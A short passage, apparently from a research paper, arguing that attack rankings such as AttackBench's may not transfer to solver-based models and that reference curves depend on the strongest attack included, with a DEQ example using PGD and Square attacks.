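A ranking like AttackBench's helps a reader choose an attack, but an attack that ranks high on ordinary networks may not work on a model that uses a solver. The reference curve is also only as good as the best attack in the set. On the unconverged DEQ of Yang and colleagues, PGD with the implicit gradient would look nearly optimal if it were the only attack in the set, but adding Square would lower the reference curve a lot.
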